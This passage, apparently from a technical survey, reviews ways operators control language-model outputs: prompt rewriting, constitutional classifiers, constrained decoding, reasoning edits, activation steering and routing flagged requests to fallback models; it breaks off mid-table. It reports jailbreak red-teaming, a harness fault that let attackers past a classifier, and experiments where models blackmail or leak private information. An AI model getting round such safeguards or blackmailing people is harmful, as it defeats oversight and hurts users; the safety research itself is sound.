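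In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce wrongful refusals by rewriting doubtful requests. They trained small guard models on about 163,000 example requests. For each new request, the guard model analyzes what the user might want, labels the request on a four-step scale from "completely unharmful" to "completely harmful", and usually writes a revised version. The system refuses requests labeled "completely harmful". If the label is "borderline harmful", the guard model tries to remove the harmful part and keep the innocent aim.

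The table compares the largest version with two ordinary guard models, which only classify requests as safe or unsafe. The attack columns cover 50 harmful requests, each tried with five attack methods, for 250 attempts per model, so 0.4% is one successful attack. The last column comes from six separate benchmarks.

| Guard model | Successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B | Successful attacks on GPT-4o | Harmless requests refused |
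|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 40% | Not reported |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 8.8% | 9.6% | 18.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 5.6% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable because refusals are counted differently. With the ordinary guards, every harmless request they flag counts as refused. With IntentionReasoner, a harmless request counts as refused only if the guard model labels it "completely harmful", not if the model calls it borderline and rewrites it into a different question. The 0.0% therefore means that the system hardly ever turned harmless users away, though some may not have received answers to the questions they asked.

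IntentionReasoner had other advantages. Some of its training requests came from the training portions of datasets behind four of the six benchmarks. The guard model was also trained using rewrite scores from WildGuard, the same model that judged whether rewritten requests were safe in the benchmark tests.

Shen and colleagues also tested ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rewriting raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 36.1% to 41.3%. When corrected for answer length, the win rate fell slightly, from 36.9% to 36.5%, so the improvement may largely reflect longer answers. The model's score on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, rose slightly from 8.44 to 8.59. The larger DeepSeek-V3 gained little or became slightly worse, and they recommend that operators of large models rewrite only borderline requests.

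### When the answer belongs to another question

Suppose a traveller asks, "Can I take two of these sleeping tablets with wine on the flight?" A rewriter set up to remove risky content turns this into "Can I take these sleeping tablets on a flight?" The model replies that most people can. The traveller doesn't see the rewritten question, so she takes the reply to mean that she can take two tablets with wine.

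The main objection to rewriting is that the model may answer a question the user did not ask, while the user judges the answer against her original question. If the answer is fluent and on the right subject, nothing in it reveals the mismatch. A filter that checks only the answer would probably pass it, because the answer is fine by itself. Someone would have to compare the answer with the original question to find the error.

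Users can sometimes catch such errors. Participants in Jahani and colleagues' experiment had the target picture beside them and could see a bad match, though not what had caused it. Someone who asked for potato kings would presumably notice the woman with freckles. But people who ask factual questions often don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the response with. The objection therefore seems stronger for text than for images, although Jahani and colleagues measured the damage only for images and call for separate research on text.

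The formula that Shen and colleagues used to train their guard model offers a way to measure the mismatch. Let x be the original request, x′ the rewritten one and y′ the answer to x′. A separate scoring model gives R(x, y′), which rates y′ as an answer to the original request. For harmless requests, the part of the training reward that concerns usefulness is based on this score. For borderline harmful requests, it is based on

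0.5 R(x, y′) + 0.5 R(x′, y′)

The second term rewards an answer that suits the rewritten question, even if it doesn't suit the original. Some change of meaning is deliberate, because the original may be dangerous. An operator could still compute the two scores separately, and if R(x′, y′) is high and R(x, y′) is low, the rewrite has probably changed the question.

A defender of rewriting can reply that the model never receives the user's question alone. Unmitigated Risk's *The Prompt Is the Meaning* points out that a system acts on the effective prompt, not on what the user had in mind. Every system prompt changes the effective prompt, so rewriting the question might seem to be another change of the same kind.

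Adding context to a prompt preserves information that replacing the request can destroy, although the defender is right that no neutral version of the prompt exists. If the software only adds text, the model still receives the user's original question, so two different questions remain different inputs. When the software replaces the question, the rewriter may turn two different questions into the same text. Given the same system prompt, the model then has no basis for treating them differently.

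In the traveller's case, the model receives the same prompt whether or not she mentioned wine. It therefore cannot warn her about the combination or tell her that it is leaving part of her question unanswered. If the operator had instead added the instruction "do not give medical advice", the model could at least have told her that it would not discuss the wine.

But an addition can be just as misleading. An instruction to "answer only the safe part and do not mention the rest" could leave the traveller with the same false impression. Additions inside the user's own sentence also act like replacements, because the model cannot tell which words the user wrote. The word "Japanese", added to the description of the old man, is an example. Anthropic's long-conversation reminders also go into the user's message, but tags separate them from the user's words.

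Operators can answer much of the objection to rewriting and still keep most of its benefits. They can show the rewritten question above the answer so the user can see what the model was answering, unless the change is meant to stay secret, as Anthropic briefly planned for some Fable 5 requests. They can also give the model both the original and the rewritten prompt, which matters more when a rewrite covers more text, as with ERGO, a method that rebuilds the prompt from a whole conversation. If an operator is unwilling to answer the original question at all, refusing is safer than answering a substitute, because the user then knows that she still has to ask someone else.

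## Controlling the answer while it is being generated

Prompt rewriting happens once, before the model produces its first token, but software can intervene at every token during generation. It can stop the answer, forbid certain tokens, edit text already produced, or alter the activations that determine the next token. Most of these methods require control over the software that runs the model, so the travel company would have to rely on its supplier for them.

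### Classifiers that watch the exchange

Anthropic trains classifiers to stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these are the most dangerous attacks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable answers at nearly all of them but could not check the answers independently.

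Training starts with a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful, but not trained to refuse, writes requests on each topic, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples to produce variations, and adds ordinary conversations. The developers fine-tune a language model on the result. To block something else later, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

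The 2025 system has two classifiers. One scores the request, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops generation if the score passes a threshold. The output classifier has to work with unfinished text, so Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. By the end of training, its prediction at token t was the highest score so far:

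p_t = max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s)

Here z_s is the raw score at token s, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum matches how the classifier works in practice, because one high score ends the answer even if later text would have been harmless.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, and none contained more than five when the researchers required full detail.

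One report seemed to succeed on all ten because of a fault in the surrounding software. The output classifier worked, but the software did not enforce its decision immediately, so participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%.

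The 0.38% figure and the thousands of hours of human attacks therefore come from different systems. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of topics, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The finding of no universal jailbreak applies only to that programme of human attacks, since Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one found in a bug bounty.

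*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. In further testing, the researchers found new attacks that got past the earlier classifiers. Some worked because the output classifier scored the answer without the request. The new attacks tended to make the model less capable. Two that did not rely on this weakness reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The researchers expected attackers to find attacks that reduced capability less.

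A single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request, replaced the two classifiers. It was more robust but used about 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, a small classifier scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can have many false positives, because each one uses some extra compute but does not by itself cause a refusal.

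In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

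Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph about a toxin, and only one goes on to explain how to make it. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token by

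w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where z̄_t is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 3, and τ is 1, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm on a harmless answer gets a high weight, as it should when one flag ends the answer.

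If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system combines the scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. In the researchers' tests, such a combination worked better than either component alone, apparently because the two tended to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that succeeded on more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

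| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system's clearest improvement is its lower cost. It adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 23.7% for the previous generation.

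Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, so the drop is smaller than it first appears. The 0.05% also comes from shadow mode, in which Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 and counted what it would have refused. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

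The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, that rate would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models and some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the programme found some for the version with small and large classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

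These classifiers can make a harmful answer less likely but cannot rule one out. The measured rates apply only to attackers like those in the tests.

### Forbidding tokens

Constrained decoding controls which token can come next. Developers use it mainly when another program has to process the model's output. For example, an agent searching for hotels may have to produce JSON text such as {"tool": "search", "city": "Berlin"}, and a missing bracket can make the call fail.

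At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid text. Let m_i be 1 if token i is allowed and 0 if it is not. The probability of token i becomes

p_i = m_i exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j m_j exp(z_j / T)

This is the softmax from earlier with a mask. The mask has the same effect as setting each forbidden token's logit to minus infinity. If the grammar is complete and the model finishes before it reaches the length limit, the output always has the right form.

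However, masking can badly distort an answer's content. Suppose a traveller asks, "Can I enter without a visa?", and the company's software accepts only "Yes." or "No." Without a mask, the model begins with "Yes" 90% of the time, but 99% of those answers continue with a condition, such as "Yes, if you have an EU passport." It answers "No." the other 10% of the time.

The mask allows both "Yes" and "No" as the first token because each can begin a valid answer, so the model still chooses "Yes" 90% of the time. It would then usually add a comma, but the mask permits only a full stop, so 90% of travellers get an unconditional "Yes."

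The software could instead let the model answer freely and discard every invalid answer. A plain "Yes." has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and a plain "No." has a probability of 0.1. Among valid answers, the share of "Yes." is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 8%

The mask has raised the share of valid answers that begin with "Yes" from 8% to 90%. To avoid this, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce valid text if it continued from there without the mask. That chance is 1% after "Yes" and 100% after "No", but the mask allows both tokens without adjusting for the difference. Calculating the chance exactly usually takes too much computation because there are so many possible continuations. Generating answers without the mask and discarding the invalid ones gives the right proportions, but here it would take about nine attempts per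 valid answer.

The corrected proportions would still not help the traveller much, because most of the model's answers amounted to "it depends". The company should add that option to the format.

*ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) cites earlier research on this distortion and tries to limit it by intervening only where the format is at risk. The system tracks whether the model is writing a bracket, a field name or a value, and constrains it less inside values. At every token, it also uses fixed rules and a small trained classifier to estimate the risk that the output will break the format. It then adds an adjustment u to the logits z, so the next token comes from softmax(z + u).

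If the risk is low, the system does nothing. As the risk rises, it favours some tokens, then lowers the temperature, then masks invalid tokens. At the highest level, it deletes the last few tokens and has the model generate them again under a strict mask, which Cruz calls rollback. Rollback happened about 0.8 times per run and never removed more than three tokens. A chatbot that streams its answers would have to hold back at least three tokens.

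Cruz tested the system on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and counted only first attempts. On three tasks that required JSON, the success rate rose from 56.7% to 76.7%. Many of the original failures came from openings such as "Sure" or "Here" before the JSON. The results for tool calls varied widely:

| Tool | Ordinary generation | ATLAS-RTC |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| Database query | 45.0% | 78.3% |
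| Send email | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| All three | 20.6% | 58.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a starting figure of 28.3% for all three tools and a final figure of 90% for search, but the separate results add up to the totals in the table.

The email calls failed mostly because the model left out required fields, such as a summary, and ATLAS-RTC could not supply them. Each email call also took 3.4 seconds instead of 1.5. On a difficult JSON task, the time fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.7 because the model no longer produced long malformed answers.

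Cruz compared ATLAS-RTC only with unconstrained generation. An ordinary mask with a complete grammar should produce valid JSON nearly every time for a format as simple as a name, an age and a city. ATLAS-RTC's 76.7% success rate would so be worthwhile only if its lighter intervention produced better content, which Cruz did not measure.

A complete mask guarantees that the answer has the required format, provided the model finishes it, while ATLAS-RTC only makes the correct format more likely. Neither guarantees that the content is true. For example, the unconditional "Yes." about the visa would pass any format check.

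### Editing the model's reasoning

Some rules concern the steps a model takes before it answers. A doctor's protocol, for example, may require a certain test before a particular diagnosis. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) enforces such rules by editing the model's visible reasoning as it appears. If a step breaks a rule, the software can replace the step or insert the required words, and the model continues from the edited text. In a programming example, a rule replaces a plan to write a tool from scratch with a plan to use an existing library.

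The researchers tested the method on sudden sensorineural hearing loss, a rapid hearing loss that begins in the inner ear or auditory nerve, and on a contrasting condition. They generated paired cases from templates and measured how often the model followed the medical protocol.

| Condition | No guidance | Asked to reason step by step | Reasoning edited by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden sensorineural hearing loss | 54.5% | 25.1% | 83.5% |
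| Contrasting condition | 1.6% | 58.9% | 77.9% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results for one condition and worsened them for the other, while editing improved results for both. Some improvement was to be expected, because the rules encoded the same protocol that defined success. The result is good evidence that written rules can make a model follow a known procedure, but weaker evidence about how well they work for patients whose cases don't fit a template.

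Edits can also affect the rest of the reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open models. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had already solved. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, made an edit and had the model continue from there eight times.

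The models usually still reached the right answer after the researchers inserted a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Larger models recovered better. In one set of runs with edits 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B was right in most of its eight attempts on 99.3% of problems, compared with 65.3% for the smallest model.

The models often needed much more reasoning to recover. The Wikipedia paragraph made the remaining reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model. The false fact made it 11% to 66% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, produced about five times as much text even after a correct and relevant addition, so its figures may depend little on the content of the edits.

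In the paraphrasing test, another model reworded the reasoning so far without changing its meaning. For seven of the nine models, this made the reasoning 22% to 62% shorter. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the deliberately false ones.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of expressed doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". After paraphrasing, the share fell to about 8%, and the models continued in the more confident style. After most other edits, the models expressed more doubt for about five sentences and often corrected the problem within them.

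A further experiment gives some support to this explanation. The researchers added "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. The share of problems solved in most attempts rose by 20.5 percentage points when the edit had inserted the start of an unrelated line of reasoning early on. It rose by about 3 points or less after the other early edits, so doubt is probably only part of the explanation. Software that operators use to tidy a model's reasoning may also remove the phrases that lead it to check its work.

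Hand-written edits can mislead researchers too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from a different run of the same model.

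The researchers compared these insertions with resampling, in which they had the model generate many possible next sentences from the same point, then chose one with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences changed the rate of blackmail or exposure very little on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour entirely.

A hand-written sentence may not fit the preceding reasoning, so the model may ignore it or quickly contradict it. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. If a hand-written expression of doubt has no effect, researchers cannot conclude that doubt is unimportant, because the model might have acted differently after generating an expression of doubt itself.

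These findings seem to conflict with the large effects in the hearing-loss experiment, where the inserted text also came from outside the model. The results may differ because Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia's rules remain active and can correct the reasoning again if it goes wrong later, whereas Macar and colleagues tested single sentences.

An operator can guarantee that certain words appear in the reasoning. That does not guarantee that the model's answer will follow from them.

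### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes the values inside the model. Bai and colleagues argue that operators need internal methods when a rule concerns what a model can recall or represent, because controls around the model cannot reach that far. The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, v is a direction (a list of the same length), and α sets the strength of the change. Developers usually choose α in advance, though a feedback loop can adjust it during generation.

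Developers can find v by collecting activations from two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) for formal answers and (1, 1) for casual ones. The direction from casual to formal is v = (2, 0). With α = 0.5, steering changes (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4), which should make the answer more formal. A negative α would make it more casual.

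Plain addition pushes every answer by the same amount, including answers that are already very formal. Capping is milder because it acts only when the activations go too far in one direction. Let v̂ be v rescaled to length 1 and let c be the limit. The projection v̂·h measures how far h extends in that direction, and capping gives

h′ = h − max(0, v̂·h − c) v̂

In the example, v̂ is (1, 0). With a limit of 2, capping leaves (1.5, 4) unchanged and reduces (5, 4) to (2, 4). The limit developers set determines how many ordinary answers capping affects.

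*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) compared a form of steering with a plain instruction in the prompt. It studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. The experiment required models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, and only five of the thirteen candidate model families qualified.

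The researchers trained one probe to estimate whether the request was ambiguous and another to estimate whether the model was about to ask a question. The system intervened only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask. It then changed the activations once, just before the reply, by setting their projection on the "about to ask" direction to a value beyond the average for replies that acted directly.

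They ran this system on Qwen2.5-3B in three rounds of 200 new requests. Failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. A simulated supervisor, which checked only some of the requests, had to step in 67, 65 and 72 times without steering and 9, 0 and 2 times with it.

The researchers also tried replacing steering with an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions. The supervisor then had to step in 80, 66 and 82 times, more than with no instruction. Steering can therefore work where an obvious prompt fails. But the researchers tested only one such instruction on one small model, and a better prompt or a more capable model could change the comparison.

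Steering slightly reduced the number of useful questions the model asked, by 2 to 4 per round out of about 93. The model also acted without asking on slightly more of the ambiguous requests, with increases from 8 to 11, 6 to 8 and 5 to 9 out of about 100. Its score on a general ability test did not change, but the test had only 12 questions, too few to detect a modest decline.

The angle between two steering directions helps explain side effects on unrelated behaviour. If both directions have length 1, moving by α along one changes the projection on the other by α times the cosine of the angle between them. Unrelated directions have a cosine near 0, so steering along one barely affects the other. Zavattari and colleagues compared the direction for asking with a "style" direction, which they found by contrasting activations under instructions to always ask and never ask. The cosine was between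 0.05 and 0.12 in Qwen but about 0.5 in Google's gemma-2-2b, so steering gemma along one direction moves it about half as far along the other.

Steering gemma along the style direction reduced the supervisor's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction trained on actual unnecessary questions. The researchers concluded that the condition for intervening matters more than which direction is used, and that the direction may have to differ between models.

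They then tried to separate the two behaviours by breaking gemma's activations into about 16,000 finer features. Changing the features specific to asking altered none of 78 decisions. Changing the most effective set of features altered seven, but it also changed the style most. In that model, at least, the researchers found no way to alter the decision without altering the style.

An accurate probe may not provide a good steering direction. In four of the five model families, activations showed that the request was clear even when the model asked an unnecessary question. Yet changing the ambiguity signal had almost no effect in the two models where the researchers tried it. Making the request seem clearer prevented at most one of 74 unnecessary questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma.

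Steering doesn't guarantee that an answer will take a particular form, or that the model will behave well with a particular probability. It changes the token scores indirectly, through the remaining layers, and doesn't rule out any token. Developers can measure how often it works, but the result may not carry over to another model. In Zavattari and colleagues' experiments, the most effective layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model, so a developer who switches models would have to find the right layer, direction and strength again.

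## Sending a request to a different model

In routing, an operator passes the request to another model, whereas prompt rewriting and steering leave the same model to write the answer. Routing needs no access to either model's internals, so the travel company could divide its customers' questions between two suppliers.

Much routing is unrelated to safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router to choose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller models handle requests after a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI kept the router for GPT-5.1 that November (Willison, 2025).

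OpenAI trains this router partly on when users switch models and which answers they prefer. That makes sense for matching each question with the model that answers it best. But a safety router has to send some requests to a model the user doesn't want, so training it on users' objections would teach it to stop intervening.

The safer destination can be a weaker or a stronger model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to less capable models, because the danger comes from the model's capabilities. OpenAI sends requests that show signs of emotional distress to a reasoning model, because it expects that model to follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

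Software can switch models before the answer begins or partway through. If a classifier flags the request, the second model can start from the same prompt and the user only waits a little longer. If the classifier flags a half-finished answer, the software also has to keep or discard the text the first model has written.

The operator has to choose a trigger and a destination, and also decide what context to hand over, whether to notify the user, and when to return to the first model. Suppose the travel assistant sends questions about medicines to a more cautious model. A customer lists her tablets, asks about malaria pills, then writes "Can I take them with the others?" If the software hands over only that last message, the cautious model won't have her list of tablets or her question about malaria pills. Without a rule for returning to the first model, the cautious model will also handle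 her later questions about hotels.

### Claude's visible fallback

Fallback means passing a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. Fable 5, for example, falls back to Opus 4.8. Section 1.5 of the Fable 5 system card, as revised on June 11, lists four subjects that trigger the new classifiers: cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; attempts to copy the model; and frontier AI development (Anthropic, 2026). The last covers narrow areas such as building the software for large training runs. Anthropic had first planned a hidden safeguard for these areas but replaced it with the visible fallback.

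The next step depends on how the request reached the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to the latest Opus model and tell the user. The Messages API, which other companies' software uses, blocks the request by default and gives a category such as "cyber". Developers can write their own retry or opt in to automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and developers can't turn it off, but the software issues an event each time.

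A customer of the travel company might therefore get a refusal where someone using Anthropic's own app would get an answer from Opus. Anyone testing the model through the API faces the same choice. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software has a setting for fallback models.

By September 2026, when Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic had extended fallback to some Opus models and begun choosing the destination model by subject. The table combines Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, with its help pages for Fable users and Opus users (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*).

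| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Advanced biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | No recommended fallback | Blocked | Blocked |

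Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and subject according to the model's capability. Opus 5 can take over biology questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic considers it less capable at long research tasks. Sending hacking requests to Opus 5 would make little sense, since its own classifiers send those to Opus 4.8. For requests to copy out the model's reasoning, Anthropic doesn't recommend another model and advises developers to change the prompt instead.

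The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a document can trigger a switch to another model even if the user typed nothing about the subject. The switch happens only when a classifier blocks the request. If the model declines to answer, the API doesn't try another model. Anthropic reports both events to developers as a "refusal", and developers can distinguish them only by the category.

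In the apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Opus users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

### OpenAI's routing for distress and cybersecurity

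OpenAI announced its safety routing in September 2025, shortly after the Raines filed their suit. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. These results are a reason to expect better answers, but they don't measure whether a distressed person is better off.

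Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o complained that other models were answering them. A user's unverified account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to September 27 and describes technical data that showed prompts going to an undocumented model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He said that the router worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

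The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than acute distress. OpenAI's announcement had allowed for this by giving distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation, though many readers would have expected something narrower. Turley's answer also didn't address the complaint about disclosure, because a user must already suspect that the model has changed to ask which one is active.

OpenAI used a different kind of routing for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that detect suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. People who do legitimate security work can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

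Many of these checks at first applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI said it planned to check single requests instead in most cases. If a developer asks one question about malware and then works on a web page, an account-level check may send both to the weaker model, while a request-level check should send only the malware question.

When the rerouting began, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice, according to OpenAI's page, which said that other versions would follow within days. On February 12, a user posted a log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. The user had worked with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, noticed in the afternoon that it had become slower and felt different, and found GPT-5.2 named in the log. The log is consistent with safety routing but doesn't establish what triggered the rerouting.

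OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It said it expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gave no figure for mistaken flags. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) relays one exchange from April in which a developer reported that the classifier had flagged routine interface work. OpenAI's representatives replied that the report would help them tune the classifier.

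OpenAI has since given users more choice about changing models. For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, GPT-5.6 pauses for an additional automated check, and the user then sees either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. Where the option appears, users can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says this control will not silently switch models in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity with its specialised cyber models on the API can instead lead to an error or a temporary loss of access.

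### Fallback or refusal

Fallback has a clear advantage over refusal when most flagged requests are harmless. Let h be the share of flagged requests that are harmful, b the average benefit of the second model's answer to a harmless request, and d the average extra harm from its answer to a harmful one. Compared with refusing everything the classifier flags, fallback does more good than harm if

(1 − h) b > h d

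In the invented example from the first section, a classifier flagged 9,999 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. Fallback would be better unless the harm from answering one harmful request was more than about 105 times the benefit of answering one harmless request. Help with a nuisance website might do less harm than that, but useful help with a biological weapon would do far more. For weapon requests, fallback is therefore defensible only if the second model can't give such help or will refuse to.

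Sending a request to a second model adds little harm if anyone can already use that model directly. Someone who wants Opus 4.8's help with a hacking request can select Opus 4.8 and ask, so rerouting the request from Fable 5 gives them almost nothing new. Opus 4.8's own safeguards also still apply.

This argument assumes that the weaker model works alone, which isn't always true. If a classifier stops a Claude answer while it is streaming, the fallback model continues from the text the stronger model has already written. It may also have the stronger model's earlier answers in the conversation. The combination could be more capable than the weaker model alone, so an operator would need to test the two together. If the answer isn't streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts without it.

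Fallback also doesn't help with requests the classifier misses, which still go to the strongest model. It can reduce misses indirectly, because a false positive gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so an operator can flag more requests. Anthropic admits that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it still had to improve precision. The risk is that operators are more likely to leave false positives unfixed when users can tolerate them.

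Whether a weaker model's answer is better than none depends on the use. A student who asks how vaccines work loses little if Opus 5 replies instead of Fable 5.1, but a business that has tested its payment software with one model may prefer an error to output from a model it hasn't tested. Anthropic lets developers name up to three fallback models, so they can limit fallbacks to models they have tested. Even then, the API returns the refusal if the chosen fallback model is overloaded.

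Refusing makes less sense when the user is in distress and may need a reply immediately. In that case, the realistic alternative to OpenAI's routing is to let the original model continue. Whether switching helps depends on how much better the second model handles the conversation and whether the sudden change of manner upsets a user who has been confiding in the first.

An operator can avoid sending requests to a different model by making one model more cautious. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The same model continues the conversation, so anyone who gets past the stricter refusals still has access to the strongest model. An operator can also interrupt the task. Notebookcheck reports that when Astra's safeguards flag an action, ChatGPT and Codex ask the user to review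 it before continuing, while a task on the API stops.

### A coding task that changes models halfway

Suppose the travel company uses an agent running on Fable 5.1, with streaming and automatic fallback switched on, to fix a login bug that keeps customers logged in after they change their passwords. The agent reads the code and concludes in its internal reasoning that an old login format looks unused but must stay because the company's mobile app still depends on it. It then repairs two of the four files.

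The agent then writes, "Both files are fixed. Next I'll test whether the server rejects an expired login." A classifier wrongly flags this as offensive cybersecurity, and the API hands the task to Opus 4.8. Under the rules in Anthropic's developer guide, Opus 4.8 receives only some of the earlier work:

| Material | Handed to Opus 4.8? |
|---|---|
| The company's instructions and the original task | Yes |
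| Earlier tool calls and their results, including the two repairs | Yes |
| The visible text of the interrupted answer | Yes |
| A tool call in the interrupted answer | No |
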